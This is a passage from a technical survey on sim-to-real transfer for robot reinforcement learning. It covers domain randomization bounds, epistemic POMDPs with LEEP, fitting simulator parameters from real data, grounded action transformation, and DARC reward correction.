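The factor $M$ reflects a real danger, which is that a policy with a low average loss can still do badly in one simulator. Suppose one policy loses 5 points in each of ten simulators, and another loses nothing in nine of them and 49 in the tenth. The second has the lower average loss, 4.9, so minimizing the average selects it, and a robot in the tenth environment loses 49 points. The version with unequal weights also explains why, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns, a range containing the true value is of little use if the distribution puts almost no probability near it.

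### Families whose members differ clearly

A small gap now requires a base policy with a small $C$. Chen and colleagues first assume, as Mutti and Tamar do, that the next-state probabilities of any two simulators differ by at least $\delta$ for some state and action. They also assume a finite diameter $D$, meaning that in every simulator the robot can get from any state to any other within $D$ steps on average.

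The base policy is the elimination procedure that Mutti and Tamar adapted, which keeps visiting the state where two candidates differ most until it can discard one of them. The shortest route to that state depends on which simulator the robot is in, and it doesn't know that yet. It therefore tries each candidate's route in turn for $2D$ steps. One of the routes is the right one, so the robot arrives within $2MD$ steps with a probability of at least one half. It needs at most $M-1$ comparisons, each with a number of visits that grows only with logarithms and with $1/\delta^4$. The loss $C$ is therefore of order $DM^2/\delta^4$ times logarithms, and the lemma multiplies it by another $M$:

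$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi_{\mathrm{DR}}) = O\!\left(\frac{D M^3 \log(MH)\,\log^2(SMH/\delta)}{\delta^4}\right),$$

where $S$ is the number of states. The bound is polylogarithmic in $H$, meaning that it grows only as a power of $\log H$. If the episode grows from a thousand steps to a million, the bound rises by less than a factor of eight, while the return at stake rises a thousandfold. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, tighten the proof and get a growth of $M^3\log(MH)$ when $D$ and $\delta$ are constants. The cube of $M$ remains, and they name it as the weakness of uniform randomization. Doubling the number of simulators makes the guarantee about eight times worse.

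Because the base policy uses only transitions, the guarantee holds in a deployment that returns no reward.

### Families whose members may be nearly alike

Without separation, two simulators can be so similar that the robot never finds out which one it is in. The base policy then starts with the most favourable candidate. Among the simulators that remain, it picks the one that promises the highest long-run average reward and follows that simulator's best policy. If the promise comes true, the robot loses nothing. If it doesn't, the next states must have been worse than predicted, because all the simulators share one reward function. The base policy keeps a running total of the difference between the predicted and the actual value of the next states, and discards the simulator when the total after $n$ steps exceeds

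$$D\sqrt{2n\log(2HM)}.$$

Each wrong candidate costs about this much before the robot drops it. Over $M$ candidates and $H$ steps, the losses add up to at most the order of $D\sqrt{MH\log(MH)}$, and the lemma again multiplies by $M$:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi_{\mathrm{DR}}) = O\!\left(D\sqrt{M^3 H\log(MH)}\right).$$

The loss per step therefore shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt H$. Chen and colleagues also prove that for any policy with memory, there is a set of $M$ simulators and a choice of the real one for which the gap is at least of order $\sqrt{DMH}$, provided that $M$ is at least 100 and the episode is long enough. This lower bound matches the upper bound in $H$, but the two differ by a factor of about $M\sqrt D$, so it is still unknown how much a large family of simulators must widen the gap.

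For a typical robot, this bound is too large to be a usable guarantee. With ten simulators, a diameter of 10 and a constant of 1 in front of the formula, it exceeds $H$, the worst loss possible, until the episode reaches about 1.7 million steps, or more than nine hours at 50 steps per second. The theorem is more useful for showing that the policy needs both randomization and memory. Without randomization, the policy never trains on some of the environments it might meet, and without memory, it cannot tell them apart. In either case, the worst loss grows in proportion to $H$.

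### When the loss is linear

A loss proportional to $H$ also appears when the assumptions fail, as Chen and colleagues show for the finite-diameter assumption. Suppose two simulators are identical except for which of two doors leads to the room where the robot can earn reward. The robot must choose a door at its first step, and the door locks behind it. Any policy loses about $H/2$ in at least one of the simulators, because the robot learns which door is right only after it can no longer switch. A robot that can break itself or fall down a staircase faces the same problem.

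Continuous parameters cause a different difficulty. If friction can take any value in a range, the probability of drawing the real value exactly is zero, and $C/w_*$ is infinite. Chen and colleagues replace $w_*$ with $\nu(\epsilon)$, the probability of drawing a simulator within a distance $\epsilon$ of reality, and assume that the trained policy's return changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance in that neighbourhood. The lemma becomes

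$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi_{\mathrm{DR}}) \le \frac{C}{\nu(\epsilon)} + L\epsilon .$$

The proof has an easily repaired flaw. It measures every simulator against the best return in the real environment, which fails if some simulators are easier than reality. The argument works if the best return also varies smoothly near reality, but the constant in front of $\epsilon$ is then larger.

The number of parameters is a bigger obstacle. Suppose the simulator has to match reality in each of six parameters to within a twentieth of that parameter's range, on either side. A uniform draw then comes close enough once in a million episodes on average, and the bound multiplies $C$ by a million. Engineers get good results while randomizing more than six parameters, so the theorem does not explain why the method works so well. One likely reason is that many parameters hardly change the best behaviour. Chen and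 colleagues show that some smoothness is necessary by constructing a large, well-structured family without it in which the loss is again proportional to $H$.

### Rewards that vary with the hidden parameter

Chen and colleagues give all simulators one reward function, and remark that their result extends easily to rewards that depend on the hidden parameters. This extension can fail, for example when there are two equally likely worlds with identical dynamics and two actions. In the first world, action A always earns 1 and action B earns 0. In the second, the rewards are swapped. The history looks the same in both worlds, so by Han and Feng's argument from the previous section, the policy's expected losses in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step. The total over the episode is $H$, so the policy loses at least $H/2$ in at least one world.

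In an episode of 10,000 steps, the loss is 5,000 points, although the $\sqrt H$ bound would imply that the loss per step becomes negligible as episodes get longer. Domain randomization may do worse. Every policy has the same average return, so training may settle on always taking A, which loses all 10,000 points in the second world.

The remark is correct for clearly separated families. In such families, the base policy identifies the simulator from its transitions and then follows that simulator's best policy, whatever its reward function, so the same proof applies. Without separation, the robot would have to compare expected and received rewards, which requires rewards in the history. A designer whose reward function varies across the family should therefore check that any two simulators with different rewards also differ in some transition the robot can reach.

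### Linear systems

Chen and colleagues also assume finitely many states and actions, while a motor accepts any torque within its limits. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), which trains a controller to balance a pole on a moving cart, observes that the known gap bounds for domain randomization rely on at least a finite set of actions. Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations*, prove a bound for continuous actions and noisy observations. They do it by restricting the dynamics to linear ones,

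$$x_{h+1} = Ax_h + Bu_h + w_h, \qquad y_h = Cx_h + z_h,$$

where $x$ is the hidden state, $u$ the action, $y$ the observation, and $w$ and $z$ are Gaussian noise. The simulators differ in the matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$. The policy tries to keep a quadratic cost, $y^\top Qy + u^\top Ru$, as low as possible.

Hu and colleagues criticise the continuous version of Chen and colleagues' theorem because it requires a good chance of drawing a simulator very close to reality, which is rare with continuous parameters. They train for the smallest worst-case gap over the family instead. If a base policy has a gap of at most $C$ in every simulator, then by definition so does the policy with the smallest worst-case gap, and the factor $1/\nu(\epsilon)$ disappears. The resulting gap is of order $\sqrt{\delta_{\mathscr E}H}$, where $\delta_{\mathscr E}$ measures the complexity of the family and grows at most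 polynomially with the numbers of states, actions and observations, up to logarithmic factors. Hu and colleagues prove that $\sqrt H$ is unavoidable here too. Their base policy needs a memory whose length grows only with $\log H$, because the influence of older observations fades exponentially.

The cost in this model depends only on the observation and the action, and the policy knows the formula. Two simulators that produce the same observations therefore have the same cost, so the swapped rewards of the last example cannot occur. The theorem also requires the real system to be stable without control, which excludes a standing humanoid and a pole balanced on a cart. The worst-case policy is good, but finding it may take a lot of computation, and Hu and colleagues leave efficient training as an open problem.

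*Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also compares average and worst-case training directly, in linear-quadratic control with a fully visible state. It examines how quickly each approaches the best cost as measurements of the system accumulate. Domain randomization, the average-case method, eventually improves at the best possible rate if the distribution is well chosen. Worst-case design does better with few measurements because it keeps a poorly known system stable. This favours worst-case training when the designer has no real data, at least when a wrong controller would make the machine unstable.

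All the guarantees above for domain randomization assume that training finds the best policy. For linear systems, *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) partly justifies this assumption. Its algorithm searches for a single memoryless controller, keeps the system stable at every iteration and never raises the average cost over the sampled systems. Under a further condition on the gradient, the remaining error shrinks by a constant factor with each iteration. Training a neural network with memory has no comparable guarantee.

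### When the training environments are only a sample

The theorems assume the policy trains on the whole family, but a real training run covers a limited number of environments. This limit matters most when each environment is a separate map or scene. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, show that the best policy in every training environment can still be the wrong one for a new environment of the same kind.

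Their example is a robot that feeds the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of every enclosure, which finds the otters 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map that marks the right enclosure. After enough training it reads the maps of all the training zoos perfectly, so reinforcement learning trains it to use the map. In new zoos it misreads some maps, and if it does so more than 5% of the time, looking through the windows would have been better.

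The map contains the whole answer, so this environment is fully observed in the usual sense, but the robot doesn't know how to read the map. Ghosh and colleagues describe this with an epistemic POMDP ("epistemic" refers to a lack of knowledge). It starts with a prior distribution over possible environments, which is updated with everything the agent saw in training. Each episode uses an environment drawn from the updated distribution, and the agent isn't shown which one. If the prior is right, a policy's expected return in this POMDP equals its expected return after training. The epistemic POMDP is a latent MDP whose members are all the environments that training has not ruled out, including ones the agent never visited.

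A policy that is best in nearly all of the simulators can still be a bad choice. Suppose an action earns 1 per step in 99% of the simulators and loses 200 per step in the other 1%, while doing nothing earns 0. Always taking the action is optimal with 99% probability, but its expected reward is $0.99 - 2 = -1.01$ per step, which is worse than choosing at random between the two.

The choice that is best on average may not be best in any single environment. Suppose two worlds are equally likely. One action gives a reward of 1 in the first world and −2 in the second, and another gives −2 in the first and 1 in the second. Doing nothing, which gives 0, is best on average but not in either world. Ghosh and colleagues prove that this can happen for policies without memory. Memory would not help either when deployment returns no reward and the two worlds have the same transitions.

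#### Guessing the same image again

Ghosh and colleagues use an image-labelling task to demonstrate the problem. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and has to say which of ten categories it belongs to. It loses 1 point for each wrong guess and sees the same picture again until it guesses right or reaches 20 steps. They trained an agent on 10,000 images with DQN, a standard version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, and tested it on new images.

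In training, the agent knows every label, so one guess is enough, and it learns one fixed answer per image. On a new image, it either guesses right at once or repeats a wrong answer until time runs out. Two variants that behaved identically in training did better on new images. One guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other tried labels in order from most to least likely.

If the first guess is right 90% of the time, a policy that always repeats its first guess loses $0.1\times 20 = 2$ points per image on average. A policy that guesses at random after the first mistake loses about 0.9. One that eliminates wrong labels loses 0.5, even if it tries the remaining labels in random order.

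Elimination needs memory. For a policy without it, Ghosh and colleagues derive the best rule. If label $y$ has probability $p_y$ and the policy picks it with probability $\pi_y$, the expected number of wrong guesses, without the time limit, is

$$\sum_y p_y\left(\frac{1}{\pi_y}-1\right),$$

which is smallest when $\pi_y$ is proportional to $\sqrt{p_y}$. With two labels at 90% and 10%, the policy should choose them 75% and 25% of the time, and it makes 0.6 wrong guesses on average. Elimination makes 0.1.

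The elimination strategy also works when deployment gives no reward, because the agent can see that the episode has not ended. A robot that tries to pick up a cup gets the same kind of information from its camera, but the block-pushing robot of the previous section does not, because it cannot see where the block stopped.

#### LEEP

Because nobody can list every environment consistent with a set of training images, Ghosh and colleagues approximate the distribution over such environments with an ensemble. Their algorithm, LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP), samples several training sets from the original environments with replacement and trains one policy on each. With 200 environments, each policy trains on about 126 different ones. The combined policy gives each action the highest probability that any member of the ensemble gives it, then rescales the probabilities to add up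 to 1. If, in some situation, one member always goes left and another always goes right, the combined policy does each half of the time. When all members strongly favor the same action, so does the combined policy. Each member earns the ordinary reward minus a penalty for differing from the combined policy, which discourages it from learning behavior that works only in its own environments.

Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP on four video games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically. They trained four policies on 200 levels with a penalty weight of 1, then tested on the full range of levels. LEEP scored higher than PPO, the standard algorithm it builds on, in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball. In BigFish, it matched PPO's score and varied less between runs. When trained on only 50 levels of Maze, PPO's score on new levels fell during training and ended below that of an untrained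 random policy, but LEEP avoided this.

Training the four policies without the penalty helped, but less than LEEP did. Averaging the policies' probabilities also worked less well than taking the highest one. Four policies only crudely represent the possible environments. The combined policy also has no memory, so it can hedge across environments but cannot work out which one it is in.

Adding randomness to a policy is no substitute, because a good policy is random only where the best action is uncertain. Ghosh and colleagues show this with a maze that branches 20 times, where the exit is at the far left or the far right. The best policy without memory picks a direction at random at the first branch and then keeps going that way, which finds the exit half the time. If it also had a 10% chance of a mistake at each later branch, it would find the exit only 7% of the time.

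### How wide to make the ranges

If the range of simulated parameters is too narrow, it may exclude the real value, and if it is too wide, the policy has to compromise. Suppose a robot has no time to measure friction and must choose a single push. Each push suits one friction value and works if the actual friction is within 0.05 of it. A policy trained on frictions from 0.5 to 0.6 learns a push that always succeeds in simulation but always fails on a table with a friction of 0.7. A policy trained on frictions from 0.2 to 1.0 succeeds at most one time in eight on average across that range, whichever push it learns.

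According to *Physical AI*, overly wide randomization ranges make a policy too cautious, and it still fails on the real robot in the same ways as before. *ZEST* (2026), which transfers athletic movements to robots without any real-world training, varies link masses only slightly because too much variation made policies either too cautious or too aggressive. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) examined how widely to vary the extra load on ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot. A range of ±1 kg gave stable walking in simulation but failed a check against ten real runs. The method settled on a wider range that was still narrower than the simulator's default of ±5 kg.

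Designers still set most ranges by trial and error. Automatic domain randomization removes some of the guesswork by starting with narrow ranges and widening each one when the policy performs well enough within it. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* credits this method with extending in-hand manipulation to a physical Rubik's Cube. But the final ranges depend on what the policy can handle in simulation, which may be far more or far less variation than reality contains. The next section covers how real data can narrow the ranges.

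The choice of which parameters to randomize matters, as does how widely they vary. In the experiments with vision-language-action models, policies trained without randomization transferred poorly. Varying the camera position and table height helped far more than varying the background, lighting or table clutter, and varying all five together worked best.

Domain randomization usually enforces safety limits only on average, so they need separate treatment. A dressing robot that presses with 90 newtons in half of its simulators and 110 in the other half meets an average limit of 100, but the real robot may still press with 110. *SPiDR* (2025) gives an example in which the trained policy breaks the limit in reality even though every simulator is arbitrarily close to the real system. The paper's remedy starts from a pessimistic estimate of how far the real value of the limited quantity exceeds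 its simulated value.

Randomizing a simulator's parameters, even over well-chosen ranges, cannot produce an effect that its equations leave out. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* describes a quadruped whose policy transferred only after engineers improved the model of its motors and randomized what remained uncertain. Cha and colleagues explain that changing a simulator's parameters affects the robot's motion in the same way as adding torque at its joints. The simulator's equations limit which torques this can produce, so randomization can cover a real discrepancy only if it matches one of them. The effects of springy joints and soft ground may not match any.

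They therefore add torques that need no physical explanation. At the start of each episode, they draw random weights for a small neural network, which turns the robot's current state into extra torques of up to 50 newton-metres per joint. They never train this network. They apply the extra torques to only half of the simulated robots so that the policy can still learn a normal gait.

With every range 10% wider than in training, the ordinary randomized policy's success rate in simulation fell from 94.1% to 89.5%, and the new policy's fell from 99.7% to 98.4%. When springs, which neither method had modelled, were added to the simulated joints, two of the three ordinary policies collapsed and the third stood still. The new policies walked at 0.36 m/s when commanded to walk at 0.8 m/s. The real robot followed commands about equally well with both methods on the laboratory floor. On a gym mat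 6 cm thick, every ordinary policy fell, and every policy trained with the random torques stayed upright.

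## Correcting the simulator with real data that carry no rewards

The ranges and random torques in the previous section are guesses about how reality differs from the simulator. Recordings from the real robot can replace some of these guesses. A recorded transition $(s,a,s')$ shows how the real robot moves, and the simulator can still compute all the rewards.

All four procedures below assume that simulation and reality have the same reward function. If the simulator's reward function is wrong, recordings of motion do not correct it.

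### Fitting the parameters

System identification adjusts the simulator's parameters until the simulator reproduces the recorded motion. Shin, Anilkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification*, treat the simulator as a black box. They run an existing policy on the robot, record its states and actions, and search for the parameters $\theta$ with the smallest prediction error,

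$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \sum_t \left\| f(s_t,a_t;\theta) - s_{t+1} \right\|^2,$$

where $f$ is one step of the simulator. The search algorithm, CMA-ES, draws a batch of candidate parameter vectors, keeps the ones that fit best and draws the next batch around them. It needs no derivatives, so it can handle the sudden forces of a foot hitting the ground. The price is a lot of simulation. The procedure in *Towards bridging the gap* (2025), for legged robots, replays recorded joint targets in 4,096 simulated copies of the robot at once, each with its own parameters.

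A small error does not prove that the parameters are right. Take a joint with inertia $I$ and damping $d$, and a controller that pulls it towards the angle $q^*$ with gains $P$ and $D$:

$$I\ddot q = P(q^*-q) - (D+d)\,\dot q .$$

Doubling $I$, $d$, $P$ and $D$ together leaves the motion unchanged, so recorded joint angles cannot determine their common scale. *Towards bridging the gap* therefore treats the gains $P$ and $D$ as known and fits the other quantities.

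Other parameters get confused only if the robot moves in an unhelpful way. Shin and colleagues show this with a system in which an input $u$ moves the state by $\theta u$ and damping $\phi$ slows it by $\phi v$, where $v$ is the velocity. If the estimate of the damping is wrong by $e$, the best-fitting $\hat\theta$ is wrong too, by an average of $\rho e$, where

$$\rho=\frac{\sum_t v_t u_t}{\sum_t u_t^2}.$$

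If the robot pushes steadily and its velocity stays at half the input, the fraction is 0.5, and an error of 0.2 in the damping causes an error of 0.1 in $\hat\theta$. If the robot alternates between strong and weak inputs so that the products $v_t u_t$ nearly cancel, the damping error hardly affects $\hat\theta$. In the experiment, simulators fitted to either kind of motion matched their own recordings to near the noise level, but only the one fitted to the alternating motion had the right parameters and predicted a new recording well. A designer should therefore test the fitted simulator on recordings that the search did not use.

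Shin and colleagues automate the choice of motion. They use the Fisher information matrix $F$, which measures how strongly the recording would change, relative to the noise, if a parameter changed. From it they compute how much information about parameter $i$ remains once all the others are free to vary:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{(F^{-1})_{ii}},$$

where $(F^{-1})_{ii}$ is the $i$-th diagonal entry of the inverse of $F$. If the other parameters can imitate the effect of parameter $i$, $S_i$ is near zero. The method divides a ten-second run into five segments, scores each parameter by the segment that isolates it best, and adds up the logarithms of the scores, so that one neglected parameter pulls down the total. The search for a good run takes up to 3,000 rounds of candidate commands, all in simulation.

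They tested this on a simulated Go2, a four-legged Unitree robot, with 50 unknown parameters. A second simulator with known parameters stood in for reality. The average error in the estimated parameters was 7.3% of the search range with the designed run and 11.2% with ordinary walking commands. They then retrained a walking policy in each corrected simulator and tested it in the second simulator. The fall rate was 22.4% for the policy from the uncorrected simulator, 2.6% for the one based on ordinary commands, and 0.7% for the one based on the designed run. Correcting the simulator with data from ordinary commands was therefore enough to get most of the reduction in falls.

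The results on a real humanoid, the Booster K1, were more modest. The fitted parameters reduced the prediction error on new recordings by 14.4%, compared with 11.9% for ordinary commands, and control improved only slightly. Shin and colleagues suggest that the onboard sensors may reveal too few of the parameters.

Predicting the next state also requires knowing the present one, including the position and velocity of the robot's trunk, which usually takes motion capture. Longer runs are also hard to compare, because a simulated and a real walk drift apart even when the simulator's parameters are nearly right. In *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching*, Dao and Fern (2026) ignore the order of the readings and compare how often each value occurs. For each joint, they sort the simulated and the real angles and average the differences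 between angles of the same rank. If the simulated angles are 10, 20 and 30 degrees and the real ones are 32, 12 and 22, the average difference is 2 degrees. They do the same for joint velocities and for the policy's actions, then add the three results. This method is related to the density-based identification in the next section, but simpler.

In a test with six unknown friction and inertia parameters, Dao and Fern added noise to the motor torques and shifted the recordings by up to a tenth of a second. At the middle noise level, their measure gave an average error of 8.3%, compared with 40.7% for matching the same joint data moment by moment and 15.6% for matching the full state, which a real robot seldom records. With clean data, all the methods found the parameters almost exactly, and the moment-by-moment ones were slightly more accurate.

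### Fitting a distribution of parameters

System identification returns a single simulator, and a policy trained only there can exploit whatever errors remain. Offline domain randomization keeps the variety of the previous section but takes the distribution from the recordings. Fickinger and colleagues describe the distribution as a Gaussian $p_\phi$ over the parameters $\xi$, with a mean and a covariance, and choose the one under which the recorded transitions are most probable:

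$$\hat\phi = \arg\max_\phi \sum_{(s,a,s')} \log\; \mathbb E_{\xi\sim p_\phi}\!\left[P_\xi(s'\mid s,a)\right].$$

The policy then trains on simulators drawn from $p_{\hat\phi}$. The method needs a fixed set of real transitions and a simulator whose transition probabilities the designer can calculate or approximate. Because the real data are fixed, nobody has to run a partially trained policy on the robot.

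Under their 2025 guarantees, the fitted mean converges in probability to the true parameters and the spread shrinks to zero as the number of transitions grows. The guarantees assume that the real environment belongs to the simulator family, that next-state probabilities are bounded and change continuously with the parameters, that the parameters lie in a known bounded region, and that every recorded transition has at least some minimum probability under every candidate distribution. The recordings must also cover enough states and actions that only the true parameters reproduce them. If the log-likelihood also changes at a bounded rate as $\phi$ varies, the convergence is almost sure, which means that, with probability 1, the estimate eventually stays as close to the true parameters as desired.

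Fitting the distribution over simulators to real transitions can reduce the sim-to-real gap a great deal. By the previous section's inequality, the gap is at most $C/w_*$, where $C$ is the loss of a good base policy and $w_*$ is the probability of drawing the real simulator. With ten equally likely simulators, the bound is $10C$. Once the fitted distribution puts at least half its weight on the real one, the bound is at most $2C$. The theorems don't give the number of transitions needed to reach that point.

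With few transitions, the fitted spread differs from the designer's uncertainty. The formula averages over parameters separately for each transition, as if the robot met a new floor at every step, whereas training keeps the floor fixed for a whole episode. For example, suppose the family has two tables, and a nudge moves the block with probability 0.9 on the slippery table and 0.1 on the rough one. In ten recorded nudges, the block moved seven times. If $w$ is the weight on the slippery table, the predicted frequency is $0.1+0.8w$, and the best fit is $w=0.75$. But all ten nudges were on the same table, and the odds that it is the slippery one are $9^4$, or 6,561 to 1. With more nudges on that table, the frequency approaches 0.9 and $w$ approaches 1.

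Recordings that miss the informative situations cause a more dangerous error. For example, one cannot infer a robot's maximum motor torque from recordings of it walking slowly on a flat floor. Fickinger and colleagues prove that the estimate then converges to the set of distributions that explain the recordings equally well, but it could end up anywhere in that set. It could even be a narrow distribution around a wrong value, and the policy would then train only near that value. It is safer to keep a wide range for any parameter that the recorded motion could not have revealed.

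Fickinger and colleagues cite DROPO (2023) as evidence that the method works in practice. DROPO fits the mean and covariance with a derivative-free search. On standard benchmarks, it transferred better than uniform randomization and two other fitting methods, DROID and BayesSim, with no new trials on the real system. The comparison supports using the data but doesn't test the theorems, which concern unlimited data and a simulator family that includes the real system.

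### Correcting the simulated actions

Grounded action transformation (GAT) can imitate some of the effects that the simulator's equations leave out. It keeps the equations and changes the actions that enter them. Karnan, Desai and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforced Grounded Action Transformation for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, describe its steps:

1. Run the current policy in reality and in the simulator, and record both.
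2. From the real recordings, train a forward model $f_{\text{real}}(s,a)$ that predicts the next real state.
3. From the simulated recordings, train an inverse model $f_{\text{sim}}^{-1}(s,s')$ that gives the action which takes the simulator from $s$ to $s'$.
4. Whenever the policy chooses $a$, send the simulator $f_{\text{sim}}^{-1}(s, f_{\text{real}}(s,a))$ instead.

Suppose a real block weighs 2 kg and the simulated one 1 kg. A force of 10 newtons accelerates the real block by 5 m/s², while the simulated block needs only 5 newtons to accelerate as much. The transformation replaces every 10-newton force with a 5-newton one, so the policy learns how a heavy block responds even though the simulated block is still light. The reward depends on the action the policy chose and the state that follows, so the simulator can still compute it. The designer then improves the policy in the altered simulator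 and starts again from step 1.

GAT gained its reputation by producing the fastest stable walk then known for the NAO, a small humanoid robot. That walk had only sixteen adjustable parameters. Karnan and colleagues found that GAT often fails with neural-network policies, which they attribute to its chain of two learned models, where the first model's errors feed into the second. Their variant, RGAT, uses reinforcement learning to train a single network that outputs the change in the action. The reward is the negative squared distance between the altered simulator's next state and the forward model's prediction.

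They tested GAT and RGAT on simulated robots, with a modified simulator standing in for reality. When the torso of the one-legged Hopper was 27% heavier in the modified simulator, GAT barely improved on a policy trained without correction, while RGAT after three rounds matched a policy trained directly in the modified simulator. With a half-cheetah 15% heavier, both methods reached that level, RGAT sooner. Their algorithm repeats its loop for as long as the policy improves in reality, so someone has to measure that improvement. Without real returns, the designer could stop when the corrected simulator predicts new real recordings as well as the noise allows.

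*ASAP* (2025) applies the idea to agile humanoid movements. It replays recorded real actions in the simulator and uses reinforcement learning to learn action corrections that compensate for the mismatch. A designer can also add a correction to the simulator's predicted next state, $f_{\text{real}}(s,a)\approx f_{\text{sim}}(s,a)+g(s,a)$, which *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) calls residual dynamics learning. A state correction can represent any discrepancy, including motions that no physical force could cause. An action correction can produce only what the simulated motors could do, so it cannot fully imitate ground that gives way under a foot.

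Dao and Fern compared three ways of altering the simulator on the Go2: new friction and inertia values, a learned correction to the policy's target angles, and a learned torque added at each joint a thousand times a second. The target was again a second simulator. When it differed from the first only in friction and inertia, fitting those six numbers worked almost perfectly, and the learned corrections either didn't help or made things worse, because their many weights are much harder to fit. When the target had a spring on one knee joint, policies trained with the fitted friction and inertia did far worse than the original policy, while both learned corrections helped.

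They then tied a spring to the rear right leg of a real Go2. They recorded joint readings and actions, but no rewards or motion capture, over 64 four-second runs, a little over four minutes in total. They used these data to fit the torque correction for one joint, then retrained the policy in simulation. The robot could not measure its own reward, so they sent it constant commands and measured by hand where it ended up, to within about 5 cm. The original policy drifted by more than 2 m and failed completely in one sideways direction, while the retrained policy drifted by at most about 0.4 m.

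### Penalising transitions that reality would not produce

DARC (domain adaptation with rewards from classifiers), introduced in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach et al., 2020), changes the reward during training and leaves the simulator's physics as they are. Suppose the real room has a wall that the simulated room lacks. Ordinary training teaches the robot to walk through the place where the wall should be. DARC adds a large penalty there, so the robot learns to go round.

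The size of the penalty follows from treating control as matching two probability distributions. Write $\tau$ for a trajectory, the whole sequence of states and actions in an episode. In the distribution the designer would like to see, a trajectory is more probable the more plausible it is in reality and the more reward it collects:

$$p(\tau)\propto p_1(s_1)\prod_t p_{\text{real}}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\;\exp\Big(\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big).$$

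A policy $\pi$ running in the simulator produces

$$q(\tau)=p_1(s_1)\prod_t p_{\text{sim}}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,\pi(a_t\mid s_t).$$

DARC looks for the policy that minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence $\mathbb E_q[\log q-\log p]$. The starting-state terms cancel, and minimising the rest amounts to maximising

$$\mathbb E_q\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)-\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)+\underbrace{\log p_{\text{real}}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)-\log p_{\text{sim}}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}_{\Delta r}\Big].$$

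Many standard algorithms already include the term $-\log\pi$, which encourages varied actions. The correction $\Delta r$ is new, and it is zero wherever the simulator is accurate.

Suppose a step onto a wet tile succeeds with probability 0.8 in simulation and 0.2 in reality. Each simulated success receives a correction of $\ln(0.2/0.8)\approx-1.39$. Each simulated slip receives +1.39, because slips are more likely in reality. The average correction for choosing the tile is $0.8\times(-1.39)+0.2\times1.39\approx-0.83$. This average is never positive, because it is minus the divergence between the simulated and real next-state distributions.

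The correction discourages the policy from using the discrepancy, but it doesn't reproduce the real return. If a success is worth 3 points, the tile is worth 2.4 in simulation, 1.57 after the correction and 0.6 in reality. DARC therefore still prefers the tile to a detour worth 1 point in both worlds, although the detour is better in reality. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the policy's real return, including the bonus for varied actions, falls at most $4R_{\max}\sqrt{\epsilon/2}$ short of the best possible. Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest return of any trajectory, and $\epsilon$ limits how far the policy's simulated and real trajectories may diverge. The proof also requires the best real policy to do about as well in the simulator. For the tile, $\epsilon$ is 0.83 and the bound is more than 7 points, although a success is worth only 3. The guarantee is useful when a good policy can avoid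 the places where the simulator is wrong.

Nobody knows $p_{\text{real}}$, and learning it for a complicated robot is difficult. DARC estimates only the ratio, with two classifiers that guess whether data came from reality or the simulator. One sees $(s,a,s')$ and the other only $(s,a)$. By Bayes' rule,

$$\Delta r=\log\frac{p(\text{real}\mid s,a,s')}{p(\text{sim}\mid s,a,s')}-\log\frac{p(\text{real}\mid s,a)}{p(\text{sim}\mid s,a)}.$$

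Suppose the data contain 1,000 simulated steps onto the tile and 100 real ones, and that 800 of the simulated steps and 20 of the real ones succeed. The odds that a successful step is real, which appear in the first term, are 1 to 40. The odds that any step is real, which appear in the second, are 1 to 10. Dividing the first odds by the second gives 1 to 4, and the logarithm is again −1.39. Without the second classifier the correction would be −3.69, mostly because simulated data are more plentiful. In the experiments, DARC did considerably worse with only one classifier.

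Anything that can happen in reality must have some chance of happening in the simulator. If the robot never slips on the simulated tile, the policy gets no practice at recovering. Eysenbach (2020), in *Maintaining the illusion of reality*, suggests adding noise to the simulator or mixing several simulators.

Eysenbach and colleagues tested DARC on a robot arm, a half-cheetah and an ant, each with one joint disabled only in the target, and on a half-cheetah with an extra obstacle. All the targets were simulated. On three of the four tasks, DARC matched or beat the final performance of reinforcement learning in the target, using a fifth to a tenth as many target transitions and none of their rewards. In a further test with a humanoid, the task reward was always zero, and falling ended the episode in the target but not in the simulator. Because the humanoid could not continue after a fall in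 the target, the correction alone taught it to stay up for nearly the whole episode.

In *DADiff*, Chen, Satheesh and colleagues (2026) replace the classifiers with a diffusion model, a network that generates data by removing noise step by step. They train it on real transitions and subtract a penalty from the reward wherever the model fits a simulated transition badly. On 16 simulated tasks with changed joints, limbs, friction or gravity, using a million simulator steps and 100,000 target steps, they report an average improvement of 8.7% in a comparison with other reward-changing methods. On three tasks, including a half-cheetah without thighs, changing the reward worked poorly, and discarding the least realistic simulated transitions worked much better. *DADiff* also trains on the rewards of its target transitions, so its results would probably be worse without them, unless the designer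 can calculate the rewards from the recorded states.

A well-trained DARC policy produces simulated trajectories that resemble good real ones, but it may behave differently in reality. *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning via Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation* (2024) adds a stage in which a new policy learns to reproduce those trajectories under the real dynamics. DARC also collects new real transitions throughout training, so a designer with only a fixed log needs an offline variant. *MOBODY* (2025) argues that the offline variants hardly explore the target environment, and instead learns a model of its dynamics in which the policy can train.

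### Why the best predictor may not give the best policy

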